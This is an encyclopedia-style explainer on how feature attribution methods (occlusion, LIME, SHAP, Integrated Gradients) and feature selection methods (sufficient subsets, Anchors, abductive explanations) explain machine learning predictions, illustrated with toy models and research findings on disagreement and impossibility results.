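# Feature attribution and feature selection: how methods for explaining machine learning models are classified

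## Explaining a prediction by its input features

Feature attribution and feature selection are two ways to explain a machine learning model's output in terms of parts of its input. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application. An attribution gives each entry on the form, such as income, debts or age, a number for how much it mattered. A selection names a few entries, perhaps income and debts, that account for the refusal. Explanations based on input features were already the most widespread kind by 2020, according to the doctoral thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020).

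Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns an output f(x), such as a price, a sentiment score or the probability of a diagnosis. A feature is one part of the input, such as a column in a table (a patient's age, for example), a word in a text, or a patch of similar neighbouring pixels in an image. The instance is the particular input whose prediction someone wants to understand.

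A small model, such as a formula with four weights or a short decision tree, can serve as its own explanation because people can read it. A neural network is also a function, a long composition of simpler ones, and anyone with the model file can print every number in it. But Camburu points out that printing the full chain of functions behind a prediction would be useless to a human. The obstacle is mostly the amount of information. In *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, an interview with Mounk, the computer scientist David Bau says that researchers can look at billions of neural signals within minutes, and that the hard part is making sense of them.

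Researchers disagree about how long this will last. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates that most neurons in a modern language model have one main job that a person can name. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts such readings can guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron with an innocent job might do something else in combination with others. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed at a full account of a network's mechanisms but now gives more weight to safety work that can bring benefits within 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Even if Cammarata is right, the loan applicant could not learn from a list of neurons and their jobs alone whether income or age led to the rejection.

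Explaining a prediction by its input features mostly bypasses the inside of the model, so the explanation may not be true of the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model depends on, and a faithful explanation need not sound sensible. Camburu recounts a medical case in which neural networks predicted deaths from pneumonia much better than older methods did. In the training records, however, patients with a history of asthma died less often than others, because doctors knew they were at higher risk and treated them sooner. If a model has learned that pattern, a faithful explanation of its prediction will list asthma as a reason to expect survival. A doctor would rightly object to the model, not to the explanation. An explanation that left out asthma would sound more sensible but would hide the model's fault.

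Feature attribution explains a prediction by giving every input feature a score for how much it mattered, so the features can be ranked. Many methods compute these scores as Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Feature selection instead picks out a subset of features that account for the prediction. This subset is usually sufficient, meaning that its features alone keep the prediction the same.

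Feature attribution and feature selection are related, but the result of one may not determine the result of the other. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a selected subset as a coarse attribution, which gives each feature a yes or a no instead of a number. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) argues that, for some predictions, the two kinds of method aim at different targets, each with a fair claim to be the true explanation. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) makes the narrower point that attribution scores do not determine exactly which subset of features is responsible for a prediction.

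Explanations also differ in scope and origin. A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. A post-hoc explanation comes from an extra procedure run after the prediction, whereas a self-explaining model produces the explanation as part of making the prediction.

### Removing a feature

Both questions can be studied by removing features and seeing what the model does. Covert and colleagues identify 26 existing methods based on this idea, including both attribution and selection methods. But most models cannot run with an input missing. A credit model with twelve input columns, for example, needs twelve numbers. The method therefore has to replace the missing input with a stand-in, called the baseline, and the choice of baseline matters a great deal.

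The simplest stand-in for a removed feature is zero. This works tolerably where zero means that nothing is there, but badly where it is an ordinary value, as it is for a temperature. A more general choice is a default value that the user picks, such as grey for a pixel or the average for a column. With text, one can also delete the word, because many language models accept inputs of any length. Camburu warns that both replacing and deleting a word can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, which can make the resulting scores unreliable. Some methods also fail to remove the feature's information. Covert and colleagues observe that blurring part of a photograph leaves a large object such as a mountain recognisable, so the model can still use it.

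Averaging avoids a bet on any single stand-in. The method fills the empty places with values from real data, runs the model on each version and takes the mean output. Zeros, defaults and averages all fit one formula. Let S be the set of features that the method keeps. Then

v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, Z) ]

where xₛ stands for the instance's own values of the features in S, Z for the stand-in values of all the other features, and E for the average over those stand-ins. The rule v is the value function. With every feature kept, v gives the model's ordinary output f(x). With none kept, it gives the output on the baseline alone. If the baseline is one fixed input there is nothing to average, and v(S) is a single run of the model.

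Feature attributions can depend heavily on the baseline, as an example from Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows. The model multiplies two numbers, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, and the instance is (1, 1), so the output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), keeping only the first feature gives 1 × 0 = 0 and keeping only the second also gives 0, so neither feature contributes anything without the other. With a baseline of (1, 0), keeping only the first feature still gives 0, but keeping only the second gives 1 × 1 = 1, so the second feature gets all the credit. Sarpong and Commey regard both results as valid because each compares the prediction with a different starting point.

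Averaging over data does not remove the problem, because the stand-ins can be drawn in two ways. Marginal replacement draws them without regard to the features kept, while conditional replacement draws them only from cases that match the instance on those features. Suppose that in the data for the multiplying model the two features are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time. With no features kept, the average output is ½ under either scheme. If the first feature is kept at 1, marginal replacement sets the second to 0 or 1 equally often. The average stays at ½, and the first feature appears to have no effect. Conditional replacement always sets the second feature to 1, so the average rises to 1 and the first feature appears to determine the output completely.

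*How do features act in an individual prediction* (2026) describes a drawback of each scheme. Marginal replacement can create combinations that never occur, such as (1, 0) here, and force the model to extrapolate. Conditional replacement keeps the combinations realistic but changes the question. If the model instead ignored the first feature and returned the second, keeping the first feature under conditional replacement would still raise the average from ½ to 1, so a feature that the model never uses would appear to matter. That is a serious defect for someone who wants to know what the model depends on, but the right answer for someone who wants to know what the feature reveals about the likely output.

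The choice of baseline also affects comparisons of attribution methods. Common tests replace features with baseline values in order of their attribution scores, or restore them in that order, and track the model's output. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods on these tests depends heavily on which baseline is used.

A value function can measure the model's performance instead of its output when only the features in S are available, either on one instance or on average over a dataset. In every case, it assigns one number to each subset of features. There are 2^d subsets of d features, which is more than a million for twenty features. That is too many values for a person to read, so a method has to condense them. Covert and colleagues distinguish attribution from selection by how a method does this. An attribution method reduces the values to one score per feature,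 while a selection method reduces them to a single subset.

### Two meanings of "feature selection"

In statistics and machine learning, "feature selection" has long meant choosing which inputs a model should have, a use that predates its application to explanations. An analyst with 500 columns drops the ones that add little, so that the model trains faster and is easier to interpret. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, call this static selection because it happens during training and permanently removes the rejected features. They contrast it with dynamic selection, which happens at run time and is repeated for each input. The model still receives every feature, and a word that is irrelevant in one review can be decisive in another.

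Despite their differences, feature selection and feature attribution have similar kinds of methods. Treviso and Martins take a standard classification of static feature selection methods (wrappers, filters and embedded methods) and find a counterpart for each among methods that explain single predictions.

| Type | Static: choosing inputs for the model | Dynamic: explaining one prediction |
|---|---|---|
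| Wrapper | Train a model on each candidate subset and compare the results | Query the finished model repeatedly with parts of the input left out |
| Filter | Rank features by a measure such as mutual information and cut the list | Rank features by how steeply the output changes with each one and cut the list |
| Embedded | Add a penalty in training that pushes some weights to exactly zero | Build in an attention mechanism that gives some words exactly zero weight |

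The mathematics also overlaps. Many selection methods search for a small subset S with a high v(S). Covert and colleagues note that if v measures the model's performance over the whole dataset, this search closely resembles the conventional problem of choosing inputs. The results still serve different purposes. An applicant who knows that a credit model uses 20 columns out of 500 still doesn't know which of the 20 led to their refusal. In work on explaining predictions, "feature selection" means the dynamic kind.

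### The sentence-scoring model

Disputes about what an explanation should contain are hard to settle on a large network, because nobody knows how the network reached its output. Camburu and colleagues therefore use models simple enough to write down in full. One of these takes the words of a review as features and scores its sentiment from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), with 0 as neutral. The model checks its rules in order and stops at the first that applies.

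| Condition | Output |
|---|---|
| The text contains "very good" | 0.9 |
| Otherwise, the text contains "nice" | 0.7 |
| Otherwise, the text contains "good" | 0.6 |
| None of these | 0 |

A gap of 0.1 in sentiment counts as significant, so 0.6 and 0.7 are different predictions, and an explanation of one may not apply to the other.

Camburu and colleagues apply the model to two sentences. It outputs 0.7 for "The movie was good, it was actually nice." because the sentence contains "nice" but not "very good". It outputs 0.9 for "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good."

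Camburu and colleagues argue that a model with four rules can teach us about networks with billions of weights, because neural networks sometimes learn to rely on simple combinations of input features, and because an explanation method will probably behave the same way on a complex model as on a simple one. The second reason is a guess, though a reasonable one. The example does not depend on it much, because if two methods disagree about a model this small, the model's size and obscurity cannot explain the disagreement.

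Removing features is easy here because we can delete words. In the first sentence, only "good" and "nice" can affect the output, so the value function consists of four numbers. The output is 0.7 with both words, 0.7 with only "nice", 0.6 with only "good", and 0 with neither. These numbers fully describe the model's behaviour on this sentence. People can still disagree about whether "good" belongs in the explanation, because the model never reached the rule for "good" but would have used it if "nice" had been absent. The second sentence adds a complication, because "very" makes a difference only when "good" comes directly after it.

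## Feature attribution: a score for every feature

A feature attribution method takes a model f and an instance x and returns one real number per feature, φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d). Most methods also need a baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) includes one in the definition, arguing that people who blame an outcome on a cause are already comparing that outcome with what would happen without the cause.

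Each score has a sign and a size. A positive score means the feature raised the model's output, and a negative score means the feature lowered it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and headache get positive scores and the absence of fatigue gets a negative one. Sorting the features by the absolute value of their scores gives a ranking.

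Users often see only a ranking of the features or the absolute values of their scores. A ranking leaves out the gaps between scores. Scores of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.01 produce the same order as scores of 0.40, 0.02 and 0.01, although the second feature matters a great deal in the first case and hardly at all in the second. Absolute values, which are common in heat maps of images, leave out the direction, which can matter most. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes an interview with a data scientist who had seen two explanations of a loan denial. A past bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one and against it in the other, and only the first gave any reason to trust the model.

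The size of a score needs a unit, and many methods get one from a property called completeness. The scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the output on the baseline b:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(b)

If the baseline is a distribution, the average output over it replaces f(b). Suppose an insurance model outputs a price of £700 for a customer and £500 for the baseline. Scores that satisfy completeness divide the £200 difference among the features, so each score is in pounds. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) treats completeness as the property that gives the sign and size of a score their meaning. A method without it can still rank features, but its scores don't necessarily add up to the difference in output.

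### Occlusion

The simplest way to score a feature is to remove it and see how far the output falls. With N for the full set of features and v for the value function,

φᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, to test whether the network had located the object or was relying on its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". The user chooses the size of the square. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares six sizes, from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels, and finds 35 × 35 a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

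Occlusion takes one extra model run per feature, but it tests each feature only while all the others are present. In the sentence-scoring model's first sentence, "The movie was good, it was actually nice.", deleting "nice" lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.6, so "nice" scores 0.1. Deleting "good" changes nothing, so "good" scores 0. The scores add up to 0.1, although the two words together raise the output by 0.7. Occlusion therefore gives redundant features too little credit. It also gives too much credit to features that affect the output only in combination. In the multiplying model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), replacing either feature with 0 takes the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1 and the total is 2.

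### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, removes features in many random combinations and fits a simple formula to the results. It has four steps:

1. Write the instance as a row of ones, one for each word or image patch, and make altered copies z′ by switching some of the ones to zeros.
2. Run the model on the input z that each copy stands for, with the switched-off words deleted or the switched-off patches greyed out.
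3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the instance, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). The width σ controls how quickly it shrinks.
4. Find the linear formula g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + w_d z′_d that makes the weighted squared error, Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))², as small as possible. The weights w₁, …, w_d are the scores.

LIME also limits the number of features with non-zero scores to keep the result readable. It picks K features and then fits the formula to those alone, so every other feature gets a score of zero.

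Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The scores showed, as the accuracy figure had not, that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

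LIME's weakness is that its scores for the same model depend on σ, as the first sentence shows. If "nice" and "good" are the only features, there are just four copies. With weights of 1 for the full sentence, ½ for each copy missing one word and ¼ for the copy missing both, the best-fitting formula gives "nice" 0.3 and "good" 0.2. If all four copies count equally, the scores rise to 0.4 and 0.3. As the weights fall more steeply with each missing word, the scores approach 0.1 and 0, the same as under occlusion.

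### Shapley values and SHAP

Occlusion removes each feature from the complete input. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, instead adds the features one at a time, notes how much each changes the output when it arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what feature i adds to S.

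For the first sentence, only two words matter, so there are only two orders to consider.

| Order of arrival | "nice" adds | "good" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "nice", then "good" | 0.7 | 0 |
| "good", then "nice" | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The other words don't change the output in any order, so they score 0. The scores add up to 0.7, which is the prediction minus the output of 0 for an empty text. Completeness always holds for Shapley values, because the changes in any one order add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none.

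Camburu and colleagues, who computed these scores, point out that the scores do not show whether the model needs both words or only one. A model that simply added 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good" would get identical scores. Deleting "nice" would reduce that model's output to 0.3, while the real model's output would still be 0.6.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula. Their value function is the model's expected output given the features in S, v(S) = E[f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ], which corresponds to conditional replacement. They also proved a uniqueness theorem about methods that approximate the prediction by adding up one score for each feature present. For a fixed way of removing features, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores account for the full output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score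 never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. The theorem is a good argument for using Shapley values with a given v, but it doesn't show which v to choose.

An exact calculation needs v for all 2^d subsets, so most implementations approximate. Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME's regression would produce Shapley values if it used a particular set of weights. For a copy with k of the d features present, the weight is

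π = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. This is KernelSHAP. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, which forces the formula to match the model exactly on the empty input and on the full one. In the first sentence, the two scores must therefore total 0.7. Taken alone, the single-word copies call for scores of 0.7 and 0.6, which is 0.6 too much in total. Both copies have equal weight, so least squares takes 0.3 off each, leaving 0.4 and 0.3 again.

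The definition uses conditional averages, but these are hard to estimate, so KernelSHAP usually assumes that the features are independent and uses marginal replacement instead. TreeSHAP, a variant for ensembles of decision trees, uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

### Integrated Gradients

A neural network's output usually changes smoothly with its input, so features can be scored using the gradient, which gives the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the instance. Using the gradient directly as the score fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature model whose output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. The output rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of 0 and an instance of 2, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the feature gets a score of zero.

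Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the instance and multiplies the result by the distance the feature has moved:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the feature's score is ½ × 2 = 1. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up slope times movement along a path gives the total change in output.

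The method is fast: Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that it takes 20 to 300 calls to the network, whereas a single order of arrival in the Shapley calculation takes 10,000 calls for an image of 100 × 100 pixels. But it needs slopes, so it cannot explain a decision tree or the sentence-scoring model, because their outputs change in jumps. Language networks first turn each word into a list of numbers, and the method works on those numbers, typically with zeros as the baseline.

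Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different scores even though both are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of its two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an instance of (1, 3). The first feature is the smaller one all along the straight line from baseline to instance, so Integrated Gradients scores the features (1, 0). The Shapley calculation changes the features from their baseline values to their instance values one at a time. The output stays at 0 until both have changed, so the second one changed gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

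### Choices that change the scores

Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements like this one to five choices behind every attribution: the value function, the baseline, the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. The conservation rule matters for methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output back through the network one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. Small models can show the effects of the other four choices.

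Shapley values depend on the choice of value function. In the earlier example, the model ignores its first feature and returns its second, and the two features always match in the data. At the instance (1, 1), the Shapley values are 0 and ½ with marginal replacement, but ¼ and ¼ with conditional replacement, which gives the ignored feature half the credit. Specialists have argued for each version, and Sarpong and Commey want every study that presents Shapley values to state which one it computed.

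Changing the baseline can reverse a ranking. In the multiplying model, a baseline of (1, 0) gives all the credit to the second feature, as before, and a baseline of (0, 1) gives it all to the first. The baseline also matters when features don't interact. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the score of feature i as its weight times (xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]). If a higher salary helps an application, a salary of £40,000 counts in the applicant's favour when the comparison group averages £30,000, but against them when it averages £50,000.

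The scores depend on the path, even when both ends stay fixed. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each of the multiplying model's features ½. A path that first raises x₁ to 1 and then raises x₂ gives all the credit to x₂, because the output stays at 0 until x₂ rises. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values.

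The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs count and how heavily. It explains most of the spread in the scores for the first sentence:

| Method | "nice" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Linear fit with weights 1, ½ and ¼ | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

All three rank "nice" first, but someone who saw only the occlusion scores would conclude that "good" was irrelevant. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including the four described here, all approximate the model near the instance with a simpler function and differ only in the neighbourhood and error measure they use. It also proves that no method can give the best approximation in every neighbourhood.

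### Disagreement between methods and between models

Toy models show that methods can disagree, but not how often they do. Krishna and colleagues first asked 25 data scientists about their use of these methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, 21 had often seen them conflict, and 24 thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable as numbers. The data scientists instead compared the set of top features, the order of the features and the signs of their scores, so Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these.

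They then ran six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and three simpler gradient methods) on models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse on a credit dataset with twenty features and worse still on news text, where most pairs gave fewer than 10% of the top 11 words the same rank. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored large image regions and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

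The overlap between top features on COMPAS looks fairly high partly because any two sets of five features out of seven must share at least three. The pattern of disagreement suggests that much of it arises because the methods measure different things. The plain gradient agreed consistently with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed consistently with gradient times input, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure how steeply the output responds to a feature. The other two multiply a slope by how far the feature is from a reference value, so a feature can easily score high on one measure and low on the other.

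Practitioners seem to have no settled way to handle conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of them, and a common reason for preferring one was the method's reputation or theory, regardless of what the explanation showed. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules such as a favourite method, five had no answer, and two would measure faithfulness. The paper's widely visible figure of 86% without a principled approach is the first two groups, or 12 of these 14 people.

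The same method can also give different scores when the model changes. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, with average test accuracies between 79.2% and 82.7%. The study computed SHAP scores only for instances on which all five models predicted the same class. The rank correlation between two models' scores was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 pairwise comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. For defendants whom both kinds of model rated high-risk, the scores attributed the prediction mainly to prior convictions for one model and to age for the other.

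The gap between model types is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so the choice of algorithm may account for some of the gap. A follow-up experiment found perfect agreement between copies of one tree-based model, XGBoost, trained with different random seeds. But XGBoost uses no randomness at its default settings, so the copies were probably identical. Two models can also put a defendant in the same class for different reasons, in which case faithful attributions ought to differ. It would be a mistake to read either model's scores as facts about the defendant or about crime.

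*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated, and the proof has been verified with the proof checker Lean. If two features carry almost the same information, one good model may rely on the first and an equally good model on the second. A faithful ranking must then differ between the two models, while a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking that always puts one of the two features ahead of the other therefore cannot be both faithful and stable.

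### What a score reveals about changing a feature

People often read a score as a prediction of what would happen if the feature changed. A rejected applicant may take a negative score for income to mean that earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The paper proves that, without further assumptions, such readings can be no better than guesses.

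For example, if a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's score to be f(x) − f(b). Let the baseline b be 0 and the instance x be 1. Model A returns its input, so its output rises from 0 to 1. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls to 1. The feature scores 1 in both models, but increasing it slightly from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify. Fix an instance x, a feature j, a distance δ, a baseline distribution, and two candidate behaviours, g⁰ and g¹, for the output as feature j moves within δ of its current value while the other features stay put. A user sees the scores and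 has to decide which behaviour the model has. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Feature j can take values in some interval that extends beyond this range, and the baseline distribution gives positive probability to the part of the interval outside the range.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include every model that follows g⁰ or g¹ within the range and is a continuous function made of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition when the two behaviours are themselves piecewise linear.

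Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models in the class that follow g⁰, that the user correctly answers g⁰. Let sensitivity be the corresponding lowest probability for g¹. Then, for any rule the user might apply to the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets ½ for both, which already reaches the limit. A rule that recognises g¹ at least 90% of the time for every model will be right at most 10% of the time for some models that follow g⁰.

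SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of the theorem's conditions, and the theorem limits what anyone can infer from their scores. The scores still correctly divide the difference between the prediction and the baseline output. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once.

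The guarantee also concerns the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They moved single features by up to 10% of their range and tested whether the scores predicted the direction or the presence of a response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a feature.

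If the model is linear, most attribution methods still recover its behaviour correctly. The plain gradient, which is not complete, can show with certainty whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. For larger changes, one can run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether changes of 5% in a group of ten features can move the output by more than 1%. This check would have no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The rejected applicant's question about income involves only one feature, and a bank could answer it by running the model again with a higher income.

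## Feature selection: a subset that accounts for the prediction

A feature selection method takes a model f and an instance x and returns a set S of features. Most methods look for a minimal sufficient subset, which Camburu and colleagues define by two conditions. In terms of the value function v, these are

v(S) = f(x)

v(S′) ≠ f(x) for every smaller set S′ inside S

The first condition makes S sufficient, because the model gives the same output with only those features. The second makes S minimal, because no smaller subset of S is sufficient. Many methods require only that S give almost the same output, or the same predicted class.

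For the sentence-scoring model's first sentence, "The movie was good, it was actually nice.", the minimal sufficient subset is {"nice"}. That word alone keeps the output at 0.7, while an empty text does not. The set {"good"} gives only 0.6, so it is not sufficient, and {"nice", "good"} is sufficient but not minimal. Unlike the Shapley values, the subset shows that "nice" is enough on its own, but it does not show that the model would have used "good" if "nice" had been missing.

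### Three ways to pose the search

Covert and colleagues find three versions of the search in existing methods. These versions give different results on the second sentence, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." The full text scores 0.9, "very good" alone scores 0.9, and "nice" alone scores 0.7.

| Search | What the user sets | Results for the second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Highest v(S) among subsets of a fixed size | The size k | k = 1: {"nice"}; k = 2: {"very", "good"} |
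| Smallest S with v(S) at or above a threshold | The threshold t | t = 0.7: {"nice"}; t = 0.9: {"very", "good"} |
| Highest v(S) after subtracting λ for each feature in S | The penalty λ | λ = 0.3: {"nice"}; λ = 0.1: {"very", "good"} |

Only a threshold set at the model's own output guarantees a sufficient subset. With a fixed size of k = 1 or a penalty of λ = 0.3, the search returns {"nice"}, which gives a score of 0.7 rather than the model's actual output. With k = 3, the search has to add a word that has no effect on the score. A fixed size or a penalty is still convenient for methods that train a neural network to select features, such as L2X, which uses a fixed size, and INVASE and REAL-X, which use a penalty.

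An exact search is rarely practical, since a review of 100 words has about 17 trillion subsets of size ten. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents a method called Sufficient Input Subsets that avoids this search. It starts from the full input and masks features one at a time, replacing each with its average value in the data and always choosing the feature whose masking lowers the output least. Once every feature is masked, it restores them in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold. The restored features form the first subset. The method then masks that subset and repeats the search on the remaining features until they can no longer bring the output to the threshold.

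For the first sentence, this procedure returns {"nice"} and then {"good"} with a threshold of 0.6, but only {"nice"} with a threshold of 0.7. In a real beer review, Carter and colleagues found three separate groups of words, each enough for a positive prediction about the aroma.

The method masks every feature before restoring any because the output can fall below the threshold and later rise above it again, so stopping at the first fall could leave an unnecessarily large subset. The procedure guarantees only that removing any single feature from the final subset would bring the output below the threshold, but removing two at once might still leave it above. For a text of 200 words, finding the first subset takes about 20,000 runs of the model.

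### Anchors: sufficient most of the time

Masking with averages tests each subset on a single altered input. The method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, tests it on many. An anchor is a rule A made of conditions that the instance meets, such as "the text contains 'not' and 'bad'". Let D be a distribution of altered inputs z, and D(z | A) the same distribution limited to inputs that satisfy the rule. The precision of the rule is the share of those inputs that get the same prediction as the instance:

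prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) ), with z drawn from D(z | A)

The rule counts as an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Its coverage is the probability that an input drawn from D satisfies the rule. Of two rules that meet the precision threshold, the method chooses the one with higher coverage. On data about people's incomes, the average anchor for a boosted-tree model (a sum of many small decision trees) applied to 9.7% of test cases and matched the model's prediction on 96.2% of those.

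The distribution D depends on the type of data. For text, the method replaces the words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. For tables, it keeps the values in the rule and copies the others from a single real row. For images, it keeps some patches and covers the rest with another photograph.

Nobody can calculate the precision exactly for an arbitrary model, so the search estimates it by sampling:

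1. Start with the empty rule, which every input satisfies.
2. Make candidate rules by adding each remaining condition in turn.
3. Draw altered inputs for the candidates and run the model on them. Most of the draws go to candidates whose precision is hard to tell apart, so a clearly bad candidate uses few runs.
4. Keep the ten most precise candidates and extend them again. Among the rules that reach τ with 95% confidence, return the one with the highest coverage.

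The search always ends, because a rule that fixes every feature is perfectly precise. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), the standard software simplifies the last step by looking for the shortest rule that is precise enough, because calculating coverage takes a lot of computation and short rules tend to cover more. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by storing rules and adapting them for reuse.

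Rules state where they apply, which helped participants in a small user study predict a model's behaviour. But an anchor can be long when the prediction is near the model's decision boundary. The income model gave one person a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine of a possible twelve conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be more useful in such cases.

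An anchor's precision also holds only for the distribution D. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) trained a small boosted-tree model to classify animals and used Anchors to explain why the model classified a pit viper as a reptile. The rule was that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. For boosted trees on two of five datasets, more than 99% of the rules from Anchors had a counterexample among all possible inputs, and on two others more than 80% did. This does not contradict the 95% guarantee, since a rule can be right for nearly all sampled inputs and still have a counterexample. The toad is in the dataset, but many of the other counterexamples may be inputs that never occur.

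### Abductive explanations: sufficient for every input

An abductive explanation allows no counterexamples. It is a minimal set S for which the following statement is true:

for every possible input z, if zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(z) = f(x)

This definition needs no baseline or sampling distribution, because it covers all the values that the other features could take. Running the model on every input would take too long, so the model is usually translated into a logical formula and given to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist. The solver looks for an input that matches x on S but gets a different prediction. If it proves there is none, S is sufficient. For the pit viper, Ignatiev and colleagues obtained a proved explanation with two more conditions than the anchor. Its six conditions are no feathers, no milk, a backbone,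 no fins, no legs and a tail.

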